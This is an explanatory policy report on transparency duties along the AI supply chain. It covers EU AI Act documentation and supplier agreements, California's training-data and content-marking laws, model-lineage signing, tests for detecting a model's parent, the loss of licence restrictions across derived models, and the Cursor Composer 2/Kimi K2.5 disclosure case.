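| Test results | Yes, in more detail for models posing systemic risk | Not listed |
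| Compatible software versions and maximum input size | Not listed | Yes |

The start-up would therefore receive the information it needs to connect the model to its product, but not necessarily enough to judge whether the model is safe. Article 53 requires the documents to give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but because the list does not include test results, a developer could try to meet that requirement with a general description.

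The Act waives both sets of documents for a model under a free and open-source licence, provided the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The waiver does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

The waiver makes sense for facts that anyone can find in the published files, such as the number of weights. It is harder to justify for facts that only the developer can record. Records of a model's data and tests are among the most useful things the developer can still provide to people who have already downloaded it. The public summary covers some of the data but none of the tests. Defenders of the waiver can reply that paperwork might discourage universities and small companies from releasing models, and that some open developers publish detailed model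 cards anyway, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. A narrower waiver could have met the concern about paperwork by excusing developers from describing what is already public while still requiring a short record of data and tests.

### Written agreements for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include software used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 25(4) requires the company that provides such a system to have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool, service or component used in it. The agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give so that the company can comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

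The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the start of the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI that is part of products with their own existing EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The Omnibus did not roll back duties already in force, such as those in Article 53. Suppliers may feel little legal pressure to sign agreements before the end of 2027, though Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, reports that customers are already asking them for clarity.

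Schnurr, a professor of information systems who wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, examines how these agreements would work when a cloud company stands between the developer and its customers. Suppose that, in the invented chain, the start-up fine-tunes the 8-billion-weight model through the cloud company's service and sells the retailer a tool for ranking job applications. The start-up wants to know whether the developer checked its training data for bias, but its contract is with the cloud company, not the developer.

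Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the high-risk system's provider and its suppliers. Read literally, it would have the start-up negotiate with the developer, which may not know the start-up exists. Schnurr instead recommends sending requests along existing contracts. The start-up would ask the cloud company, which would ask the developer and pass back the answer.

The weak point is the cloud company's request to the developer. Article 25(4) barely covers what suppliers owe one another, so whether the developer must answer depends on its contract with the cloud company. Schnurr calls for official guidance on how far up the chain the obligation should pass. Article 53 partly fills the gap by requiring the developer to make its basic documents available to companies building on the model, even if they have no contract with it. If the model qualifies for the open-source waiver, the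 start-up cannot rely on that duty either.

Some information is held by companies other than the developer. The Act requires the start-up to keep its system's automatic logs, but only those under its control. When the model runs on the cloud company's machines, the start-up may have access to only some of the logs, or none. Schnurr suggests that agreements state which logs a supplier keeps and let the customer obtain them when it suspects a risk.

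Answers can also go out of date. The developer may update the model, or the start-up may connect its tool to a collection of documents that changes every day. Schnurr therefore proposes that agreements combine what he calls "push" and "pull". With push, the supplier sends information without being asked, which suits changes that the customer would not know to ask about. With pull, the customer asks, which suits questions that depend on how it uses the model. Push requires the supplier to stay in contact with every affected customer, which is easier for a cloud company with billing records than for a developer that has published its weights.

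### Suppliers that do not know they are suppliers

Now suppose the start-up turns its tool into an agent that checks applicants' claims online, using a search engine and a university's public database. The agent connects to them only while it is running. The university doesn't know it is contributing to a hiring decision, and the start-up may not know in advance which sites the agent will visit, so they have no chance to sign an agreement. On a literal reading, the university could still become a supplier to a high-risk system. The open-source exemption would rarely apply, because free websites are not usually open-source software.

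Schnurr would avoid this by limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk system's provider for that system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service. But such a clause would not protect a supplier that had a contract for the system and knowingly accepted the high-risk use, for instance because it had marketed its product for that purpose.

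The limit protects the university but leaves the start-up without assurance that the database is accurate. Only the start-up can record which sites its agent visited, what it found there and when. A duty based on control would require the start-up to keep that record and, when a mistake could lose someone a job, to restrict the agent to sources the start-up has checked.

Schnurr's limit could also weaken the rule for open-weight models. Article 25(4) keeps general-purpose models within the duty even when they are open source. But a start-up that downloads the weights from a repository usually accepts only a standard licence unrelated to its hiring tool. Under Schnurr's test, the model's developer would probably owe the start-up no help.

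CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrower duty. The practical case for limiting the duty is still strong, because nobody can negotiate with a website that an agent has not yet chosen.

### The trade-secret objection

Suppliers also worry that sharing information would expose trade secrets. The Act's preamble states that the duty to help customers should not compromise these secrets, which Schnurr takes to include source code, internal documents and weights. Suppliers may also regard performance figures as sensitive, and details of security weaknesses could help attackers. But the provider of a hiring tool needs to know how well the model performs and where it fails.

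Schnurr would require suppliers to provide, at a minimum, any information relevant to compliance that customers cannot reasonably obtain themselves. In return, customers would have to tie each request to a specific legal obligation, and suppliers could refuse broad or speculative requests. The more a component affects the system's risks, the more customers could ask about it.

He would also have suppliers share information differently depending on how sensitive it is. They would publish general facts, such as a model's purpose, and share test procedures under confidentiality agreements. The most sensitive material, such as where the developer got its data, could go to a regulator or a trusted outside firm that checks it on the customer's behalf. Contracts could set up the outside check, but Article 25(4) does not itself provide a legal basis for giving information to a regulator instead of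 the customer.

An outside check answers the objection well when the start-up needs assurance more than detail, for example about how the developer screened its data. It works badly when the start-up must guard against a weakness itself, because it can't defend its product against a problem that only the checker knows about. Schnurr also acknowledges that contracts may fail when one company has much more bargaining power, or after a serious incident, when cooperation matters most.

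### How explanations lose accuracy

Even willing suppliers can pass on misleading information. Hopkins and colleagues studied a hiring tool built from several companies' models, where the last company must explain each decision. That company can examine only its own model, so it must combine its own explanation with those from its suppliers.

The explanations in the study estimate how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. In a hypothetical example, one company's model produces a skills score that rises by 2 points for each year of experience, and a second company's model produces a hiring score that rises by 3 points for each point of skill. A year of experience therefore adds 2 × 3 = 6 points to the hiring score. But if each company overestimates its effect by 10%, the combined estimate is 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high. With five companies making the same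 error, it would be 61% too high.

Real errors will not all be in the same direction, but Hopkins and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error can still grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

They then tested the idea on artificial supply chains of small neural networks, varying the length of the chain and the number of suppliers each model had. The synthetic data had 12 features per case. In each of 50 trials, they explained the results for 100 inputs twice, once with access to the whole chain and once by combining the separate explanations. They used LIME, a common technique that tests how a model responds to slightly altered inputs, with 50 or 100 altered inputs per explanation.

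The two kinds of explanation diverged more as chains became longer and models had more suppliers. The researchers also calculated how much a rejected applicant would have to change to reverse the decision using each explanation. The change was consistently bigger with the combined explanation, so an applicant who relied on it would do more than necessary.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that lawmakers who require explanations should either limit the size of supply chains or demand greater accuracy from suppliers as chains grow. A company could avoid the problem by testing its suppliers' models directly, but this takes hundreds or thousands of queries, which could raise its costs many times over.

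They also conclude that companies should be careful about passing any kind of information along a chain, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. A statement that a developer used 15 trillion tokens is just as accurate after ten companies have copied it, but errors build up when each company makes a new estimate or summary. If requests travel along contracts as Schnurr recommends, the cloud company should therefore forward the developer's original test report, marked with the model version, instead of writing its own summary.

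### California's training-data law

When a developer publishes information, anyone can read the original without sending requests through the supply chain. Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their own websites before making a system available to Californians, even free of charge. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's 12 topics for the summary, which include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, how the developer cleaned them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

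*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no exemption for small companies and no general exemption for open-weight models. The law also sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

The law also applies to companies that alter other people's models. Its definition of a developer, which appears in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3110*, that includes fine-tuning that materially changes what a system does or how well it performs. The start-up would therefore have to publish a summary if its fine-tuning changed the shopping assistant that much. (The EU has its own threshold for treating a modifier as a provider.)

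The law is less clear about which data the start-up must describe. It requires documentation of the data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests the start-up only has to describe its customer-service conversations. But the summary must cover datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include the original 15 trillion tokens. The narrower reading fits the principle of control, because each company would describe the data it chose. Under the broader reading, the start-up would have to describe data it had never seen and could do little more than repeat the original developer's summary.

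xAI challenged the law in December 2025 in *X.AI v. Bonta*, arguing that it was too vague, violated the company's right to free speech and would destroy its trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. He found that the summaries could help consumers choose between models. He also found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, though he saw "a distinct possibility" that it might. Weld (2026), in *XAI Fails To Block California's Disclosure Law*, reports that xAI also failed to show that the law would affect its trade secrets.

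The ruling left open the questions that matter most to modifiers. When xAI pointed out the difference between "training" and "development" data, Bernal replied that the court would need more evidence to decide what the terms meant. xAI also asked whether it would have to describe the data behind systems it licensed or adapted from other companies. Bernal did not answer because xAI had not alleged having any such systems.

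A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, so developers must still comply with California's law. xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

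The summaries companies have published so far support California on this point. OpenAI's covers its systems as a group and sorts their data into broad categories, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly broad. Such summaries reveal few secrets, but they are also of little use to a start-up that wants to know what went into a particular model.

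## Recording which model a model was made from

A training-data summary helps only people who know which model they have. The retailer in the invented chain may not know which model its shopping assistant was made from. Model lineage is the record of the earlier models used to make a model and the changes made to them. With that record, the retailer could look up the original model's licence and test results, and would know that a flaw found in the original might also be in its assistant.

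Anyone who receives a model can ask whether the file is unaltered, who issued it, and which model it descends from. Good evidence on one of these points doesn't settle the others. A file may arrive exactly as a well-known company issued it even though the company lied about which model it started from. (Output marks, the labels on AI-generated content, don't help here, because they concern what a model produces and not its ancestors.)

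### Checking a file and its issuer

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Even a tiny edit produces a completely different code. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

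The start-up can use a hash to check its download:

1. The developer calculates the hash of its weight file and publishes it.
2. The start-up downloads the file from the repository and calculates the hash of its own copy.
3. If the two hashes match, the start-up has the same file, down to the last digit.

The published hash is the weak point because an attacker who replaced the file on a website could also replace the hash next to it, and the two would still match.

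A digital signature deals with this by showing who vouched for the hash. The developer creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software signs the hash with the secret key, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact hash. An attacker without the secret key can swap the file but can't produce a valid signature for the replacement. The start-up still has to make sure that the public key is the developer's, for instance by getting it from the developer's website.

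### Signed lineage statements

Both checks stop working as soon as someone modifies the model. When the volunteer quantises it to 4 bits per weight, each weight must take one of 16 values. If those values are 0.05 apart, a weight of 0.2371 becomes 0.25. The new file has a different hash, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The start-up's fine-tuning has the same effect, because training adjusts the weights. The mismatch doesn't show how much has changed, since a careful conversion and deliberate sabotage both produce a hash that looks unrelated to the original.

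Each modifier therefore has to sign a new statement that gives the hash of the new file, the hash of its parent and a description of the change. In the invented chain, the statements would look like this, with letters standing for the hashes:

| File | Parent | Change | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Trained on 15 trillion tokens | Developer |
| B | A | Quantised from 16 bits to 4, with a named program and settings | Volunteer |
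| C | A | Fine-tuned on customer-service conversations | Start-up |

If someone later fine-tunes the volunteer's version, the new statement names B, so readers can trace the new model back through B to A. If any modifier publishes no statement, readers can't use the record to trace models derived from that modifier's version back to A. The volunteer doesn't have to give a real name, because a signature can show that the same person issued several files under one pseudonym.

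Outsiders can sometimes check the volunteer's claim by converting file A themselves. With the same program, version and settings, they should get a file with the same hash as file B. Some conversion methods also use sample text to decide how to round the weights, so the volunteer would have to publish that text too. The start-up's claim is much harder to check this way, because its conversations are private and repeated training runs often differ slightly.

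Somebody has to test each new version of a model, even when the statement about its parent is honest. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) note in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that a model can appear harmless until someone quantises it. The statement helps people find the right earlier tests, but it doesn't show that the new version is safe.

### Bills of materials and forged records

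The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. A model usually consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list. It stores the signature in a separate file that is distributed with the model. If the developer includes the tokenizer and prompt template in the list, the start-up can also detect changes to them.

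The developer can sign with its own long-term key or through Sigstore, a public service that links a signature to an account, such as an email address, and records it in a public log. Sigstore uses each key only briefly, which reduces the risk of theft. Batzolis and colleagues list exposed signing keys among the risks of model signing. They also say that many models reach users without an integrity check because no standard is widely used.

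An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software in an AI product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for listing software components, now cover AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX has a field for naming a component's ancestors. The start-up's bill would list the fine-tuned model, the original model, the software that runs them and the conversations. If the retailer kept such bills for all its AI products, it could search them for a model with a newly discovered flaw.

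For this to work, the developer has to sign its release and protect its key. The repository has to keep the signature with the files and show users the signer's identity. A modifier has to check the parent model before changing it and sign a statement about the result. The retailer has to ask for the bill of materials and read it, since suppliers have little reason to maintain a document that no customer uses.

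The cloud company is a special case because its customers never receive the weights. It can check the file it loads and give customers the hash, but they have nothing to compare the hash with. A signed statement from the company is still useful because it identifies who made the promise if the promise later proves false.

A forger can steal a key and sign a malicious file in the developer's name, or register a similar-looking account that may fool people who don't check the signer carefully. The simplest method is for the start-up to name a false parent in its statement. Every signature would still be valid, because a signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true. Batzolis and colleagues warn that people can also forge AI bills of materials, and that a very detailed bill can expose trade secrets and help attackers choose a target.

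### Testing for an undeclared parent

When a modifier declares no parent model, or a doubtful one, the most direct way for researchers to look for the parent is to compare weights. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models that different companies train from scratch end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from similar text. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes most of them only slightly.

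Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). The test estimates how likely the observed similarity would be if the two models had started from separate random weights. It correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models.

A dishonest modifier can defeat a simple comparison of weights by rearranging them. The units inside a network's layer have no natural order, so someone can shuffle them and adjust the connections to match, which changes the file but not the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test, which matches units by how they respond to inputs. It still worked after such rearrangement and even after individual layers were retrained, though it lacks the first test's exact guarantee on false alarms. Both tests require the weights of both models,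 so an outsider can't use them on a closed product.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The test sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a group of unrelated models, and counts how often the suspect gives the same next token as each of the others. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, the test reports a link.

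Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 700 of 1,000 prompts and with the most similar unrelated model on 500. The gap of 20 percentage points is about nine times the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so luck is very unlikely to explain it. If the counts were 520 and 500, the gap would be smaller than one standard error and would prove nothing.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. When the test reported a link, it was right 90–95% of the time, and it found 80–90% of the real links. These are good results for an investigator with a particular suspicion, but a repository that screened every upload would get a larger share of false reports. If 100 of 10,000 uploads secretly descended from a certain model, a test that found 85% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce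 85 correct reports and 99 false ones. A positive result is therefore a reason to ask the uploader for an explanation, but not enough to justify removing the file automatically.

A test based on answers can give a wrong result for several reasons. Heavy retraining can erase the resemblance between a model and its parent. Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can create a resemblance between models that share no weights. Two models fine-tuned from the same original may look like parent and child. On a hosted service, hidden instructions and filters also change the answers. The test can only compare models that someone has chosen to include, so the investigator has to think of the right parent first.

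### How licence restrictions disappear

A fine-tuned model inherits much of what its parent can do, but it keeps the parent's terms of use, including any limits on harmful use, only if the modifier restates them. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly those terms stop being visible as models are modified. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between parents and derived models. Among the models at the start of a lineage, 1,916 had licences restricting harmful uses. The researchers followed 133,812 descendants of these models for up to ten generations.

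The share of descendants that still showed such restrictions had a half-life of 1.31 generations, which implies that about 59% would still show them after one generation and about 20% after three. Earlier studies of Hugging Face had already found licences changing between parent and child models, and the new result is the rate at which restrictions are lost over successive generations.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could work out from the public record which terms applied to a model. The record was clear enough for 38% of models one generation from the source, around half at some points in the next three generations, and only 9% at the seventh. They define the "governance horizon" as the first generation at which fewer than 20% of models have a clear record, which is the seventh. Raising the threshold to 30% would move the horizon only to the sixth.

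Under the study's strict definition of a clear record, a model fails if its own page has no recognisable licence, even when the page links to a parent whose terms are plain. A determined reader could therefore recover some of the lost restrictions by following the links. The study also relies on software to find parents and classify licences. This software performed well in checks (it found about 94% of the links, for example), but it would miss a parent that a modifier had completely hidden. As Xu and colleagues stress, none of this affects the law, so a restriction may still bind a company that has no way of discovering it.

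PyPI, the main library of shared software for Python, offers a comparison. Starting from packages whose licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it open, average licence strictness fell by about half after one step, then largely levelled off. The two measurements are not identical, but there is good reason to expect a difference, because a Python package normally has to name the other packages it needs in order to install properly, while a fine-tuned model runs without any mention of its parent.

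Hugging Face could make the parent's terms harder to lose, because it controls the upload process. Xu and colleagues simulated two kinds of rule for models with missing licences. One applies an ancestor's terms to the model. The other requires a declaration for every model and assumes restrictive terms when no ancestor has a clear licence.

| Share of models with missing licences that the rule reaches | Horizon if terms are copied from ancestors | Horizon if every model needs a declaration (average) |
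|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 generations | 7.3 generations |
| 50% | Little or no change | 8.5 generations |
| 75% | Anywhere from 7 to more than 30 | 19.8 generations |

Copying licences from ancestor models achieves little at first because many lineages have no clear licence to copy, and one unclear ancestor leaves its descendants unclear too. Requiring uploaders to declare a licence avoids that problem, but the simulation overstates the benefit. Assuming restrictive terms makes a model's status definite but not necessarily correct, and a real uploader might pick the most convenient licence from a menu. It is better to require the parent's identity, since the uploader nearly always knows it and others can test the answer.

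Xu and colleagues would go further and attach licence information to the weights themselves, or have repositories keep a register of derived models. Information inside a weight file could still be lost during conversion unless the conversion program copied it. The developers of the few popular conversion programs could therefore preserve many records with one change to their software.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

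A prominent case in 2026 involved Cursor, an American company that makes a popular program for writing code with AI. On 19 March it launched its own coding model, Composer 2. Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributed the model's quality to "our first continued pretraining run", which it said gave the company a far stronger base for further training. The post didn't mention that the run had started directly from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI.

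VentureBeat reported that a developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours. He routed the traffic from his copy of Cursor through a program that let him read it, and saw the model name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in the requests. ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.) Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection with its previous model, and soon blocked it again. A customer quoted Kimi's licence in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* and asked the company to confirm or deny the link.

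Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed that Composer 2 was built on a Kimi base. He said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into that base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor the day after the launch, in a statement reproduced in Willison's *13 posts tagged "kimi"* (2026). Moonshot added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosted provider, under an "authorized commercial partnership".

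| Company | What it knew | What it could have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, the commercial modifier | The base model and all its own changes | Both, from the first day |
| Fireworks, the hosted provider | Which model it was running for Cursor | The base model, if its contract with Cursor allowed |
| Moonshot, the developer | That Cursor had authorised access; its statement doesn't say when it learned of Composer 2 | The partnership, if its contracts allowed |
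| Cursor's customers | Nothing about the base, until Fynn's post | Nothing; they could only ask |

Cursor must have known which model Composer 2 was made from. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company compared possible base models on their knowledge of code and ability to keep track of a program's state, and then chose Kimi K2.5. Cursor trained it further in two stages, first on a large dataset of mostly code and then on realistic programming tasks. Fireworks AI says that Composer 2 "builds on Kimi 2.5", and that Fireworks supplied the computing service that ran the model during the second stage. Because Cursor knew the parent model and wrote the announcement, the duty to name the parent belonged first to Cursor on a control-based view.

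The licence made the same company responsible for naming the model, though for commercial reasons. Willison quotes a clause that Moonshot added to an otherwise permissive licence. It requires a company to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in the user interface of any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative, if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor had only about a million daily users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). But the newsletter offthegridxp, in *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?*, put Cursor's revenue in February 2026 at a rate of $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is more than eight times the threshold.

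As written, the clause applied to Cursor, and a mention in a blog post or technical report would not have satisfied it. It is less certain whether Cursor broke the licence, because Moonshot owns the model and can agree different terms with a particular customer. In its statement, Moonshot called the arrangement authorised but didn't say whether Cursor still had to display the name. VentureBeat concluded only that Cursor may not originally have met the requirement.

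The technical tools would have helped customers very little. Cursor offered Composer 2 only as a service, so customers had no file to hash and no weights to compare. They could have compared its answers with Kimi's, but they would first have had to suspect Kimi, and Cursor's extensive retraining might have hidden the resemblance. Fynn succeeded because somebody had left a revealing name in the traffic. For a hosted product, a signed statement from the modifier, backed by a penalty for lying, would be much more dependable than detection by outsiders.

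Cursor has since become more open. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush names the base model and thanks the Kimi team. According to Cursor's current product page, *Composer*, the later Composer 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5, and 85% of the computing power went into Cursor's own training.

Moonshot has changed what it requires of companies that host its models. According to Willison, the licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires a separate agreement with any company that sells access to models as a service and, together with its affiliates, earns more than $20 million in a year. The agreement lets Moonshot find out who is running its model commercially, but it doesn't inform users as a label in a product does. It could also require hosts to report which products their customers build on the model, though users would learn this only if someone published it.

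The base model's identity soon also mattered because the model was Chinese. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". A customer with the same concern in March could not have learned the base model's origin from the launch post.

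## Marking AI-generated content: California's attempt to bind every actor

Composer 2's customers knew they were using AI, though they didn't know which model. People who come across a picture or voice recording online often can't tell whether AI was involved. An output mark is a visible label or hidden signal showing that AI made or altered a piece of content. For marking to work, one actor has to add the mark, others have to leave it in place, and someone has to look for it. California's AI Transparency Act gives duties to nearly all of them. The state rewrote the act in September 2026, after a dispute over whether a developer can revoke an open-source licence.

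### Visible and hidden marks

A visible mark is a caption, logo or spoken notice. Anyone can read it, and anyone with an image editor can crop it out.

Signed metadata is a hidden mark stored in the same file as the picture. It can name the system that made the picture, and a digital signature shows who issued the information. The dominant format is Content Credentials. WITNESS (2026), a civil-society group that helps people record and preserve video evidence, explains that the signature covers the file's exact bytes, so cropping a picture or saving it in another format breaks the link. The editing program can issue a new credential that refers to the old one, but if it doesn't, the picture loses its history. WITNESS found this to be one of the most common ways that pictures lose their history on major platforms.

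To add an invisible watermark, a program changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can read. Suppose the pattern is 48 bits (ones and zeros) long. In a photograph without a watermark, each bit would match by chance half the time, so the detector would typically find about 24 matches. If it reports a watermark only when at least 44 bits match, it will wrongly flag about one such photograph in 1.3 billion. Unlike a digital signature, the watermark can still be verified with up to four damaged bits.

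Editing can still damage a watermark too much for a detector to recognize it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an official analysis for legislators, warns that common screenshot, compression and editing tools can strip watermarks relatively easily. It also describes how someone could make a real photograph look fake by running it through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else.

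### Marks in the weights and marks in the software

Suppose the developer in the invented chain also publishes an image model. The simplest way to mark its pictures is to run a separate program after the model generates them. Customers of the developer's own service can't access that program, but someone who downloads the weights can delete it or load the weights into software that doesn't include it. The volunteer could even lose the mark accidentally by converting the model for a program that doesn't support marking.

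The developer can instead train the model to produce watermarked images. The watermark remains when someone runs the model with different software, though further fine-tuning may weaken or remove it. Signed metadata doesn't work this way, because putting a secret key in a public model would let anyone sign in the developer's name.

| Mark | Who can add it | How it gets lost | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
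| Visible label | Whoever runs the model or publishes the content | Cropping or editing | Anyone who looks |
| Signed metadata | Whoever runs the model and has a signing key | Screenshots, re-saving, platforms that strip it | Anyone with a program that reads the format |
| Watermark from separate software | Whoever runs the model | Deleting the software from a downloaded copy, or heavy editing of the picture | Whoever has the matching detector |
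| Watermark trained into the weights | The developer, or a modifier that retrains the model | Further fine-tuning, or heavy editing of the picture | Whoever has the matching detector |

A repository can't add any of these marks, because it never handles the pictures. At most it can check whether an uploaded model comes with marking software.

### The duties of 2024 and 2025

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), passed as SB 942, applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These developers had to offer users a visible mark for pictures, video and audio, and put a hidden mark in all such content their systems created. The rules did not cover text, so answers from the retailer's shopping assistant would not need a mark. The hidden mark had to give the developer's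 name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. Developers also had to provide a free public detection tool, which matters because a developer may have the only detector for its own watermark.

A developer that licensed its system to another company had to require by contract that the licensee preserve the system's ability to add hidden marks. If the developer learned that a licensee had disabled this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. A developer owed $5,000 per violation, and each day counted as a separate violation.

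AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed the act's start from January to August 2026 and extended it to other businesses. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) describes the additions. From January 2027, large platforms, such as social networks and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users, must detect marks and let users inspect them, and may not knowingly strip them. Sites that offer models for download may not knowingly provide a system that does not place the required marks. The act calls these sites "GenAI hosting platforms", although they need not run any models. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must build hidden marking into new devices so that genuine recordings can carry proof of their origin.

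Most of these duties fall on the actor with the control needed to carry them out. For example, a platform's own software determines whether metadata survives an upload, so the platform can obey a rule against stripping it. The revocation duty is different because it relies on the end of a licence stopping the licensee from using the model. This largely works when the start-up uses the model through the developer's service, since the developer can cut off access. If the start-up has its own copy of the weights, the model keeps working, and the developer would have to go to court to stop its use.

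### Can a developer revoke an open-source licence?

For many open-weight models, the developer may not have the right to end the licence. In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, in asking California to change the rule. The state was then considering SB 1000, a bill to amend the act. The draft shortened the deadline to 72 hours and required licences to say that the developer could end them if the licensee disabled marking. GitHub argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, which is why people can safely build on one another's work. It also called the rule unnecessary, because the act already covered companies that modify and deploy AI systems.

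Bradley Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. He pointed out that the GPL, a widely used free-software licence, ends automatically when someone violates its terms. Looser licences such as MIT let people who pass on software add their own terms, which could include a marking requirement. He also considered the dispute moot because the generative AI systems in wide use are not free software, and he noted that GitHub had not named any system the rule would affect.

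Kühn is right that GitHub's description of open-source licences was too broad. The GPL's permissions last only as long as the user follows its conditions. But removing a watermark doesn't violate those conditions, because the GPL lets people modify the software. A reply on the Software Freedom Conservancy's social-media page makes this point about every open-source licence. Because the licensee would have done nothing wrong, a developer that terminated the licence would itself be in breach. The same problem arises with Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. Apache 2.0 lets users change the software and describes its copyright permission as perpetual and irrevocable.

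Kühn also relies on a GPL clause that requires anyone who cannot satisfy both the GPL and another legal duty to stop distributing the software. The clause resolves the legal contradiction only by ending distribution, which would do little to reassure an open-source developer.

Adding a marking condition to the licence would work for a developer's next release, but it would not bind people who already have copies under the old terms. A licence that forbids certain changes is also no longer open source in the usual sense.

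Kühn's claim that these systems are not free software is correct for popular services that run on a company's servers. Under a strict definition, it is also correct for most open-weight models, because their developers do not release the training data. But the conflict comes from the licence, whether or not the model counts as free software. Black Forest Labs had released its FLUX.1 schnell image model under Apache 2.0, so at least one coalition member used a licence of the kind in dispute. GitHub could have made a stronger case by citing this example.

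WITNESS found Kühn's analysis persuasive and asked legislators to keep the termination rule, arguing that termination was the only tool against a licensee that removes the marks and carries on. This was fair under the 2024 act, which gave a start-up with fewer than a million users no marking duty of its own. It was less accurate under SB 1000, which proposed to remove the user threshold. A start-up that offered the public its own altered version would then probably have to mark content itself, and the state could sue it directly.

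Commercial developers had a different complaint. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the trade group TechNet objected that the bill left developers to police their customers. TechNet also wanted an exemption for systems supplied to businesses, because a developer may not know or control what those businesses' customers generate.

### What SB 1000 changed

SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. The final text, which the news organisation CalMatters (2026) publishes, keeps termination as an option but no longer requires it:

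1. When a developer grants a licence, it must tell the licensee about the licensee's duties under the act.
2. If it learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to terminate the licence or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice must bring the system back into compliance, or stop using and offering it. It has 96 hours to do so and tell the developer which it did, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).
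4. If the licensee does not report back, or reports that it did neither, the developer must inform California's Attorney General.

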